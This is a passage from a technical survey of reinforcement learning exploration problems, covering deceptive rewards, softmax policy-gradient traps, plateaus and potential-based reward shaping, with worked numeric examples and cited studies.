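In the Hallway experiment, the agent steers a small ball that starts at one end of a long, narrow room. A goal near the start gives a reward of at most 0.1, and a goal at the far end gives 1.0. The SAC agent found the near goal and stayed there. With DEEP added, it also found the near goal first but soon moved on to the far one.

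A corridor suits this method because new states lie in only one direction and lead to the better goal. In a second version, the only goal was a very small one close to the start. Random movement found it sooner than DEEP, which spent time exploring the rest of the room. On four standard control tasks, DEEP did at least as well as SAC, while the plain bonus made SAC much worse on two. When Whitney and colleagues removed the helpful starting positions and graded rewards from these tasks, DEEP learned much faster than SAC. The plain bonus helped on two of the modified tasks and hurt on the other two.

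DEEP can still miss a distant reward if the task policy never proposes the actions that lead there. Whitney and colleagues therefore recommend using it with algorithms that keep their policies varied, such as SAC.

### Planners and deep learners in deceptive games

An agent that can simulate the future does not have to find a distant reward by chance, but it may not look far enough ahead to see it. Anderson and colleagues call a game a greed trap if a small early reward leads the player into an action that makes a larger reward unattainable. The table shows how often their 36 game-playing programs made the better choice, with ten runs per program.

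| Game | Tempting choice | Better choice | Successful runs out of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, level 1 | Collect the nearby coins | Take the other path, which has more coins | 116 |
| Invest | Keep the points already collected | Pay some now and get more back later | 124 |
| Flower | Pick flowers at once | Let them grow until they are worth up to 10 points | 133 |
| SisterSaviour | Kill three hostages for 2 points each | Rescue them for 1 point each, then defeat enemies worth 14 | 14 |

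An option to finish early can also trap an agent. In a game where the player should collect exactly nine items, 235 runs succeeded when the game continued until time ran out. When Anderson and colleagues added an exit that let the player win immediately, only 48 runs succeeded.

*Superstition in the Network* tested A2C, a deep policy-gradient algorithm that has to learn from experience what its actions do, on some of the same games. The researchers trained five agents per game for five million frames each. On the two smallest DeceptiCoins levels, the agents learned to take the better path, though the second level took several times as long as the first. On the third level, where the paths were longer, they settled for the nearby coins.

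In the game Flower, the agents' scores fell as they trained. At first they were slow to reach the flowers, which gave the flowers time to grow. As the agents learned a faster route, they picked the flowers earlier. They ended with an average of 229 points, while a planner using A* search averaged 605. The larger reward was never far away, but the agents had to collect less for a while to get it.

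In the game Invest, the player must give up points before getting more back. The untrained agents sometimes paid all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. With training, they learned to avoid the immediate loss, and later went back only to the banker who repaid soonest, although another offered a better return. While waiting for the money, they ran to a far corner, apparently because they had been there when an earlier payment arrived. *Superstition in the Network* compares this to the superstitious habits of pigeons fed by a timer. Even so, A2C scored higher than five of the six planners in this game, so neither learning nor planning protects an agent in general.

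### Subgoals that earn nothing

A reward may also be missing exactly where the agent needs it. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) study tasks where every route to the goal passes through a bottleneck that earns no reward. They argue that these unrewarded bottlenecks matter more than how often the agent receives rewards.

In their first experiment, Molinghen and Lenaerts measured reward density as the share of possible moves that earn a reward. In a small grid, three of the 101 possible moves led to the exit and earned a reward. They then blocked up to four unrewarded moves, which raised the density from 2.97% to as much as 3.09%. An agent moving at random reached the exit less often because it had fewer ways to get there. A higher density can therefore go with a harder task, although the change in density was tiny and the blocked moves explain the whole effect.

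The main tests use a game in which four agents must cross laser beams to reach an exit. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass. Each agent that reaches the exit earns a point, as does each gem collected along the way. An agent that walks into a beam of another colour loses a point and ends the episode. Crossing a beam earns nothing, so a team that has not yet learned to cooperate mostly loses points near the lasers.

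Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms on this game for four million steps each, with 16 runs per algorithm. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, are designed to find useful subgoals by themselves, but they did no better than VDN, a simpler method without subgoals. When the researchers added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, all five solved the game. MASER may have failed because it judges possible subgoals by their expected return, and a crossing has a low expected return until the team can finish the task.

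A smaller version of the experiment, with two lasers, varied the timing of the extra reward. Agents learned the best policies when the reward came immediately after a crossing, and each step of delay, up to four, made the policies worse. The number of rewards was the same in every case, so a designer who adds a reward for a subgoal should give it as soon as the agent reaches the subgoal.

Molinghen and Lenaerts conclude that no remedy exists for unrewarded subgoals that the designer has not identified. They also tested a method that searches for bottlenecks in a map of the visited states. It worked well for one agent, less well for two and not at all for three, and its computing time grew exponentially with the number of agents. But all five learning algorithms used epsilon-greedy exploration, with ε falling to 0.05 within the first 50,000 steps, so the experiments do not show whether agents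 with deep exploration would have learned to cross the lasers without extra reward.

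## Why policy-gradient learners stay near a mediocre solution

An epsilon-greedy agent tries every action at a fixed minimum rate, but a policy-gradient agent usually has no such minimum. It explores by sampling actions from the policy it is learning, so once an action becomes rare, the agent learns little about it. The agent can then stay near a mediocre solution for a very long time, even if it computes the policy gradient exactly.

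### The policy-gradient formula

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write the gradient of the expected return V as

∇V = 1/(1 − γ) · E[∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and then following the policy. E is the average over the states the policy visits, with later visits discounted, and the actions it takes there.

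Most of the theory concerns softmax policies. These give each action a preference θ(s, a) and choose actions with probability proportional to e^θ. The formula then becomes

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a),

where d(s) is the share of discounted time the agent spends in s. A(s, a) is the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Even an action with a large advantage gets a tiny update if the agent rarely takes it or rarely visits the state where it would help.

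### Three actions and no noise

If there is only one state and each episode lasts one step, the gradient for each action is its probability times its advantage. The average reward in this example is 0.892.

| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.00108 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.00784 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.01 | −0.892 | −0.00892 |

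The preference for the best action rises, but the preference for the second action rises seven times as fast. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between preferences, so the best action's probability falls even though the gradients are exact. This happens because the worst action pulls the average reward below 0.9, which makes the second action better than average.

With a learning rate of 1, the best action's probability falls to 0.57% after about 460 steps. By then the worst action has become rare enough for the best one to recover. It returns to 1% after about 1,340 steps and reaches 50% after about 2,000. If the worst action did not exist and the second one started at 99%, the best action would reach 50% after about 540 steps.

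Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the condition for avoiding this initial setback. When the policy almost always takes the second action, the best one gains on it only if

π(best)/π(worst) ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from best to worst. In the example, the ratio would have to be at least 4.5, and it starts at 1. The closer the two top rewards are, the higher the required ratio. In their own simulation, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the agent started with a 94% probability of taking the worst action, 5% for the second and 1% for the best. The policy was drawn towards the second action and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

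Shifting a little probability directly from the second action to the best one would raise the expected reward, so the second action is not a local optimum here. Gradient ascent eventually finds the best action, but how long it takes depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that this sensitivity is unavoidable when gradient ascent optimises an expected reward through a softmax, and call it the "softmax gravity well".

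### Slow escape and permanent commitment

In practice, an agent has to estimate the gradient from the actions it takes and the rewards it receives. Whether it can then get stuck permanently depends on the update rule.

Under the ordinary softmax rule, taking an action with reward r and probability π raises its preference by (1 − π)r times the learning rate. In the example, taking the second action raises its preference by only 0.018, and the increase shrinks as the action's probability approaches 1. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that no action's probability can fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent never stops trying any action. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in such one-state problems, the policy converges to the best action with probability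 1 at any constant learning rate.

The natural policy gradient rescales the update according to how much each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy with exact gradients, it adds each action's reward to its preference, so the best action's preference gains 0.1 on the second action's at every step. In the example, the best action overtakes the second after 46 steps.

The sampled version is much riskier. It divides each observed reward by the probability of the action taken, which makes the estimate correct on average. With a learning rate of 1, taking the second action then raises its preference by 0.9/0.98, or 0.92, and leaves the others unchanged. Each repetition cuts the odds of trying anything else by about 60%, so the agent has a 97% chance of taking the second action forever.

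Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that the sampled natural gradient can commit to any wrong action with positive probability. They define a "committal rate", which measures how quickly an algorithm becomes certain of an action if it samples only that one. They also prove that an algorithm with no outside information about which action is best either converges to the best action with certainty, but no faster than 1/t, or converges faster and sometimes fails permanently. Their analysis assumes noiseless rewards. They note that PPO, often interpreted as a form of natural gradient, has achieved outstanding results on difficult tasks, so the risk does not make such methods useless.

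Subtracting a baseline, here the policy's average reward, from each observed reward can remove the risk. In the example, taking the second action then raises its preference by 0.008 instead of 0.92. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that with this baseline, the sampled natural gradient can converge to the best policy. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) recommends drawing actions from a separate policy that takes every action often enough. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) analyses training on a policy's own samples weighted by their reward, and finds that data from a different policy can speed up convergence, but only under certain conditions.

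Because rewards are noisy, the learning rate matters even for the ordinary rule. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time version with two nearly equal top actions and many bad ones. While the agent is learning to avoid the bad actions, noise leads it to favor one of the top two. If that is the worse one, the agent may keep taking it for the rest of a long run. To prevent this, the learning rate has to be on the order of the squared difference between the top two rewards, or 0.0001 for a difference of 0.01. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) adapts the positive result, that a small enough learning rate works, to discrete steps. The need for a small learning rate is consistent with *Small steps no more*, because an agent that is certain to recover eventually may not do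 so before its run ends.

### When policy gradient has no bad local optima

In the seven-cell row, always staying in cell 3 is a true local optimum. The trap disappears if episodes can start in any cell with any number of steps left. An agent that starts in cell 6 with one step left soon learns to go right. Going right then becomes the better choice in cell 5 with two steps left, then in cell 4 with three, and then in cell 3 with four.

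Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version of this for policies that can set the probability of every action in every state separately. A policy's shortfall from the best one is at most

1/(1 − γ) · M · G,

where G is the largest rate of improvement the gradient predicts for a move towards any other policy. If G is zero and M is finite, the policy is optimal, so there are no bad local optima. M is the distribution mismatch coefficient, the largest value over all states of

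(share of discounted time the best policy spends in the state) / (share of training episodes that start there).

If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state where only one episode in 1,000 starts, M is at least 100. The bound on the number of steps for one form of gradient ascent grows with M², so this state can make the bound 10,000 times larger. In the seven-cell row, where every episode starts in cell 3, M is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. If episodes started equally often from all 28 combinations of cell and steps left, M would be at most 28.

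For softmax policies, Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent converges to the best policy if every state is a possible starting state and the learning rate is small enough. Their proof doesn't bound how long this takes, and they conjectured that the time could grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states. Mei and Osband cite a later proof by Li and colleagues that escaping a poor policy can take exponential time, even with exact gradients.

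The policy must also be flexible enough. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, describe an agent that can be on the left or on the right. Each period costs 1 if it stays on the left, nothing if it stays on the right and 2 if it switches sides. The policy has a single parameter, the probability p of choosing right, which applies on both sides. With γ = 0.9 and a start on the left, the total discounted cost is

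10 + 19p − 27p².

The loss is 10 if the agent never chooses right and 2 if it always does. But as the probability p of choosing right increases from 0, the loss rises to 13.3 at p = 0.35 before it falls, so gradient descent from any lower p ends at p = 0. Starting some episodes on the right does not remove this trap. The best response to a policy that always chooses left is to stay on whichever side the agent is already on, and a policy with one fixed probability of choosing right cannot do that.

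Bhandari and Russo prove that, with exploratory starts and some technical conditions, there are no bad local optima if the policy class contains every such improvement of its members. A class that contains the best policy but lacks some of these improvements can still have bad local optima.

### Plateaus

Even without a local optimum, learning can stall on a plateau, where the gradient is too small to be useful. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an example with two states, i and j, in which the agent can stay or switch. Staying in i gives an average reward of 1, and staying in j gives more. At first the agent spends about 80% of its time in i and 20% in j.

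Staying is better in both states, so the gradient raises the probability of staying in each. But each update is proportional to the time spent in the state, so the agent learns to stay in i faster than in j. It then visits j less often, which slows learning there further. The average reward levels off at 1, and the share of time in j drops as low as one step in 10 million. With exact gradients the agent eventually escapes, but an agent that learned from samples would hardly ever visit j.

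Agarwal and colleagues analyze a chain of states where only the far end gives a reward and one of four actions leads towards it. If the agent chooses that action with probability below 1/4 in every state, their bound puts the gradient below 10⁻⁷¹ for a chain of about 600 states, even though the policy's return is at least 75 below the best possible. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding a number that small to a probability of 0.2 leaves it unchanged. This reward is flat rather than deceptive, but a reward that first leads the agent into a poor policy can leave it on the same kind of plateau.

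Plateaus can also occur when one network has to learn several things. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, found that because an agent's behaviour determines its future data, progress on one part of a task can slow learning of the others. The agent then learns the parts one at a time, with plateaus in between, even when learning them together would be faster.

### Natural gradients, entropy bonuses and wider starts

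In the two-state example, the natural gradient removes the weighting by time spent in each state. Kakade, in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, found that this cut the time to the best policy by a factor of 10 million. The natural gradient also did far better than the ordinary gradient at Tetris. In a smaller version of the game, the ordinary gradient eventually reached the same score, so in that version it was slow rather than trapped. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and a softmax policy, the natural gradient gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, whatever the mismatch coefficient. When the gradient is estimated from samples, the learner again risks committing to the wrong action.

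An entropy bonus rewards the policy for being random by adding λ times the policy's entropy, −Σ π log π, to the return. In the three-action example with λ = 0.1, the gradients become 0.0056, −0.0011 and −0.0044, so the best action's probability rises from the first step. But the bonus also changes the optimal policy. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus takes the best action only 73% of the time, so designers who want the best action every time have to reduce λ later.

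The entropy bonus also helps less as an action gets rarer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore study a stronger penalty, the log barrier, which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. They prove that with this penalty, the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the problem and the mismatch coefficient. At best, the entropy bonus and the log barrier keep the agent behaving randomly, but neither reveals a reward the agent has never received.

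Kakade and Langford's remedy is a restart distribution, which lets training begin in states the agent would seldom reach by itself. In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues instead build up a set of policies that together cover the environment, and use that set to direct exploration.

Mei and Osband change the update itself by weighting each action's contribution according to its advantage times its surprisal, −log π. In the three-action example, with their temperature setting at 1, the best action gets a weight of 0.62, the second 0.50 and the worst 0.016. The worst action hardly affects the update, so the best action's probability rises immediately. They prove that this method converges to the best policy when every state has its own parameters. They also construct a case with shared parameters where it settles on a poor policy. But in a test with a neural network that classified handwritten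 digits, it recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary gradient.

### Spatial and temporal sparsity

In Vastola and Rajan's model of an agent moving towards a target, learning is slow mainly because few actions earn a high reward (spatial sparsity), and much less because the reward arrives only after a sequence of actions (temporal sparsity). Learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. Dividing the movement into more time steps does not delay when the agent first reaches the target reliably, and only adds a second, quickly converging phase in which the agent straightens its path to save effort.

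They also calculate the learning time under the best possible exploration, where the random variation in the agent's movements always matches the remaining distance to the target. Learning time then grows with the cube of the distance, so an agent six units away needs only about three times as long as one four units away, instead of 10,000 times as long. The time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and this exploration requires knowing where the target is.

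Variation between episodes can have a similar effect without that knowledge. When the target's position depends on features that vary widely, the policy's weights on those features first move away from their correct values. This spreads out the agent's movements, so it hits the target more often and has more rewards to learn from.

The model is much simpler than most learning problems. The agent chooses all its movements before the episode begins, and each time step has its own parameters, so the mild effect of temporal sparsity may not carry over to a network that responds to observations during the episode. Vastola and Rajan also keep the penalty on effort close to zero in most of their calculations. A larger penalty could make the reward deceptive, because far from the target, the only gradient the agent can detect favours moving less.

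## Shaping potentials that keep the best policy but slow learning

A penalty on effort can change which behaviour an agent learns, and so can any hint that a designer adds to a reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer adds the discounted change in a shaping potential Φ,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

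to the reward for moving from s to s′. Their theorem protects the final answer, but it sets no limit on the time an agent needs to find it. A misleading potential can make the search much longer than no potential at all.

### Why the hints cancel

Klassen's (2016) lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, starts with an example of an added reward that draws a learner away from its goal. A bicycle loses 1 on every step and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting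 point.

With a potential, the agent pays back on the way down whatever it gained on the way up. Over an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))].

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later state, leaving only γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent's choices cannot affect Φ(s₀), and in a task that never ends the other term goes to zero. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Near-best policies remain near-best, but shaping also leaves every local optimum in place, because it shifts the returns of a policy and its neighbours equally.

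Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some task. A designer who knows nothing about the task's rewards and transitions therefore needs this form to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

When episodes end, the leftover term γ^N·Φ(s_N) can change which policy is best, because the agent's actions affect which final state it reaches. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent earns 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. To prevent this, the potential of every final state has to be zero. Setting only the last step's shaping reward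 to zero would not be enough, because the states just before the end could have equally uneven potentials.

This condition also applies to a state where a time limit ends the episode, although the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ shows that the condition also matters in multi-agent games, where a large potential on a final state can create a new equilibrium in which the agents accept a loss.

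### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. If both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their estimates. The shaped agent's correction is the learning rate times

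r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

Moving each potential next to the estimate for its own state gives

r + γ·max[Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is the second agent's correction. Their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect an agent that chooses by comparing actions, as epsilon-greedy and softmax agents do. The two agents behave identically. Wiewiora extends the result to related methods such as Sarsa, and concludes that a designer with a table of estimates might as well write the potentials into it and leave the reward alone.

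A shaping potential is therefore a first guess at each state's value. Wiewiora warns that if these guesses are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. If they are too high and actions have predictable results, polynomial time is enough.

The ideal potential is V*, the value of each state under the best policy. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, point out that with this potential, the best action in every state earns an expected reward of 0 and every other action earns less. The agent can then recognise a mistake without waiting for its consequences. But V* is what the agent is trying to learn, so designers have to approximate it. In one of the grid worlds Klassen describes, an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, so the potential estimates V* as minus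 the number of cells to the goal divided by 0.8.

### A false hill in seven cells

The numbers from the seven-cell row can also serve as potentials. In this version, the agent earns 1 for every step it stays in cell 7 and nothing elsewhere, the run never ends, and γ = 0.9. Staying in cell 7 forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which equals the potential there. The potential is too low in every other cell and has a misleading local maximum at cell 3.

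| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Value under the best policy | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

An agent in cell 3 gets 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 for staying and 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 for stepping left or right. The trip to cell 7 gives rewards of −1.2, −1.1, −1 and 9, for a discounted total of 3.56. The trip is well worth making, but each of its first three steps gives a lower immediate reward than staying in cell 3.

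Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at 0, replaces an old estimate completely with each new result, and has tried each action in cell 3 once. It rates staying at −0.3 and both moves at −1.2, so it stays. Staying leads back to cell 3, where the best estimate is now −0.3 instead of 0, so the second stay lowers the estimate for staying to −0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.57. The next three stays lower it to −0.81, −1.03 and −1.23. After five stays in all, moving looks better, if the estimates for the neighbouring cells have not changed.

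Under Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent behaves as if it had no shaping rewards but started with a value estimate of 3 for cell 3. It gets no reward there, so each stay removes a tenth of the remaining value. The neighbouring cells lose value in the same way, and the hill slowly flattens as the agent moves back and forth over it. At a learning rate of 0.1, each stay would remove only 1%.

A flatter hill gets the agent to cell 6, but not necessarily to cell 7. In the equivalent version without shaping, all three actions in cell 6 start at 0. If the agent goes right before it goes left, its estimate for going right rises to 9 and it has found the route. If it goes left first, that action gets a positive estimate, which can shrink but never reaches 0, so the agent then goes right only when exploring, with a chance of 1 in 30 per visit at ε = 0.1. An agent that never explored and broke ties at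 random would have a 50% chance of never reaching cell 7. With no potential, the same agent would wander to cell 7 in 54 steps on average.

Adding a constant c to every potential leaves the differences between states' potentials unchanged, but it changes how the agent learns. Each shaping reward gains γc from the next state and loses c from the current one, so with γ = 0.9 it changes by −0.1c.

| Constant added | Reward for staying in cell 3 | Reward for stepping right | Stays before moving looks better |
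|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | −1.2 | −2.1 | 2 |
| 0 | −0.3 | −1.2 | 5 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.9 | Never |
| −9 | +0.6 | −0.3 | Never |

With 9 added, no cell's potential is below its true value. The hill only has to fall from 12 to about 9 before cell 6 can match it, and going right from cell 6 starts at 9 instead of 0, so the agent is certain to try it. With 9 subtracted, staying in cell 3 earns a positive reward. An agent that starts there, stays on its first step and never explores will stay forever, even though the best policy is still to go to cell 7, which is worth 12.6 with these potentials, while staying is worth 6.

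### Heuristic depressions

Research on real-time search, where an algorithm has to move before it has worked out a complete route, deals with the same problem. Learning Real-Time A* stores an estimate of each state's distance to the goal. It moves to the neighbour that appears to be on the shortest route, and raises the estimate for the state it is leaving if the neighbours' estimates show that it was too low. A heuristic depression is a region where the estimates are too low compared with those around it. The U-shaped dead end is one if the straight-line distance serves as the estimate. The algorithm keeps moving around inside the depression until it has raised the estimates enough to make the way out look shorter.

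A depression in estimated cost corresponds to a hill in the potential, and the agent removes either one by visiting the same states repeatedly. In real-time search, each move has a cost that keeps pushing the estimates up, so the algorithm always escapes the depression if the space is finite and the goal is reachable. The seven-cell row has no move cost, so each visit removes only a share of the remaining hill, and the hill shrinks more slowly as it gets lower. Subtracting 0.9 from the reward at each step would fix this. Adding 9 to every potential would have the same effect, because it would give the agent the same rewards.

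### Optimistic and pessimistic starts

With a finite table of states, shaping leaves the myopic exploration gap unchanged, so it should not help an epsilon-greedy agent, but in practice it often does. Dann and colleagues explain this mismatch with a binary tree of H levels in which only one leaf gives a reward. The shaping potential is equivalent to assigning 1 to every state on the path to that leaf except the root. The agent then earns 1 for a correct first move and loses 1 if it later takes a wrong turn, so an agent that considered only the next reward would make every choice correctly.

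If the agent's estimates start at 0, it finds the best policy within O(H/ε) episodes. If they start at −1, the correct moves after the first one look no better than the wrong ones until the agent happens to complete the path, which takes about 2^(H−2) episodes. For a tree of 20 levels and ε = 0.1, these come to roughly 200 and 262,000 episodes, ignoring constants. The agent also needs exponential time if it starts at 0 without shaping. Dann and colleagues conclude that shaping helps here by making the initial estimates optimistic, and that epsilon-greedy exploration contributes nothing to the gain.

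The result means that nobody can judge a potential without knowing the agent's initial value estimates. Shaping can still be useful, since every value-based agent has to start from some estimates.

### Matching the shift to the learner

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this dependence into a rule for choosing the constant. Let Q₀ be the initial estimate for every action. The first time an agent tries an action, its estimate rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Steps to a higher potential should pass this test and other steps should fail it. To add an amount b to every reward, the designer adds b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state that does not end the episode. Müller and Kudenko recommend

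b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where r is the reward the task itself gives on an ordinary step.

Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's initial value estimates don't suit it. On a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal value function V* as the potential, agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. When estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. When they start at −1, a poor action can turn out better than estimated, so the agent repeats it.

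Their main Gridworld tests used a potential based on the number of cells to the goal, with γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift b matched the formula, which gives −0.05, 0 and 0.05 for these estimates. When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift was again the only one that led to the best policy in time, but some of the five runs failed completely. With initial estimates of 0, the formula then gives b = 1, which lowers every potential by 20 except at the end of an episode. The last step therefore gets an extra reward of 20 wherever the episode ends, even if the 250-step time limit cuts it off. Some agents kept returning to a cell where the time limit had ended an episode.

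Müller and Kudenko then tested shifts on deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table of estimates with a neural network.

| Task | Reward per step | Potential based on | Shifts b that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole: keep a pole upright on a cart | +1 | How upright the pole is | 0 and below |
| Mountain Car: rock a weak car out of a valley | −1 | The car's speed | 0 and 1, with 1 best |

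The averages cover ten training runs per setting. The direction agrees with the formula in both tasks, although in Cart Pole the exact shift hardly mattered as long as it was not positive. Positive shifts kept the Cart Pole score close to zero.

A second problem remains after the shift. If potentials are positive, a step in the right direction earns a positive reward only when it raises the potential by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. On a 25-by-25 grid with γ = 0.95 and a potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1, each correct step adds 1/48. Once the potential is above 0.4, the agent therefore loses reward for every correct step until it reaches the goal. To fix this, Müller and Kudenko use an exponential potential, 32 raised to the power of the original potential. Each correct step then multiplies the potential by 1.075, which is enough to outweigh the discount.

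Their rule makes an agent follow the potential as closely as possible, which helps only if the potential is right. In the seven-cell row, Q₀ and r are both 0, so the rule gives a shift of zero, and the agent has to gradually unlearn the hill. Adding 9 to the potentials breaks the rule and makes the agent explore more, so that it tests the potential instead of trusting it.

### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient agent may have no initial estimates that a potential could improve. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged but can increase the variance of the gradient estimate. Shaping changes the return from any step onwards by −Φ(s), where s is the state at that step, because the other terms cancel as before. The potential therefore acts like a baseline, which affects the noise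 in the gradient estimate but not its average.

A one-step episode shows how large the effect can be. A softmax policy chooses between two equally likely actions with rewards of 1 and 0. The gradient estimate for the first action's preference is half the return if the agent takes that action and minus half the return if it takes the other.

| Potential of the starting state | Estimate after the first action | Estimate after the second | Average | Variance |
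|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 22.6 |

A good potential removes all the noise from the gradient estimate, and a bad one adds enough to hide the signal. But if the task's reward is flat on average around the current policy, the shaped reward is too, so no potential can supply the missing signal. The proof applies to gradients calculated from complete returns. An actor-critic method replaces part of the return with a learned value, so a potential can still help or misdirect learning through that value, as it does in Q-learning.

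### Admissible potentials in model-based learning

The agent can also be protected from a potential that is too low by a condition on the potential itself. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combined shaping with agents that learn a model of their environment. One such agent is R-max, whose optimism consists in assigning the highest possible value, V_max, to "unknown" states. According to Grześ, they argued that R-max stays optimistic if the potential is admissible, which means that

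V*(s) ≤ Φ(s) for every state s.

"Admissible" is a term from heuristic search for an estimate that never makes a route look worse than it is. The potentials in the seven-cell row are not admissible, and 9 is the smallest constant that makes them so.

Grześ disputes that R-max needs this condition. When R-max plans a path from s₀ to the first unknown state s_N, the potentials of the known states in between cancel, so shaping changes the planned return by γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). As long as unknown states have potentials of zero or more and final states have zero, the plan is at least as optimistic as before. Grześ attributes the stricter condition to an extra V_max term that Asmuth and colleagues added to their formula by mistake.

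The weaker condition is easier to meet but less useful, because with V_max still in the plan, the potential mainly affects the order in which the agent visits unknown states. If a designer is sure that a potential is admissible, the agent can use it in place of V_max and skip every state that could not lead to a better route than the best one it knows.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove how much exploration an agent can avoid in this way. Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, starts with a rough value for each state and multiplies it by a factor β large enough that the result is never below the true value. It caps its own value estimates at this upper limit and uses the rough values to scale its exploration bonuses. If the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the rough values indicate that the goal is on the right, it can leave the left half largely unexplored.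 The main term in their bound on lost reward then depends on the number of states that the rough values could not rule out, rather than the total number of states. The influence of the rough values also fades without any special schedule, because each state's bonus shrinks as the agent visits that state more often.

The designer does not have to know β, since the algorithm can find a suitable value as it learns. But scaling cannot fix every hint. In the seven-cell row, cell 6 has a potential of 0 and a true value of 9, so no β is large enough. Even if the potential there were 0.1, β would have to be 90, and the cap in cell 3 would be 270, which is too high to rule anything out.

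### Harmful hints and how to discount them

Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014) deliberately included a flawed potential in a Mountain Car test in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*. It rises towards the goal on the right, although the car must first back up to the left to gain momentum. A second potential rewards height. All learners learned from the same stream of random actions, so the potentials could not influence exploration, and any effect had to come from the value estimates. Each step gives a reward of −1. The table gives average scores over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes.

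| Potential | First 20% of the run | Last 20% of the run |
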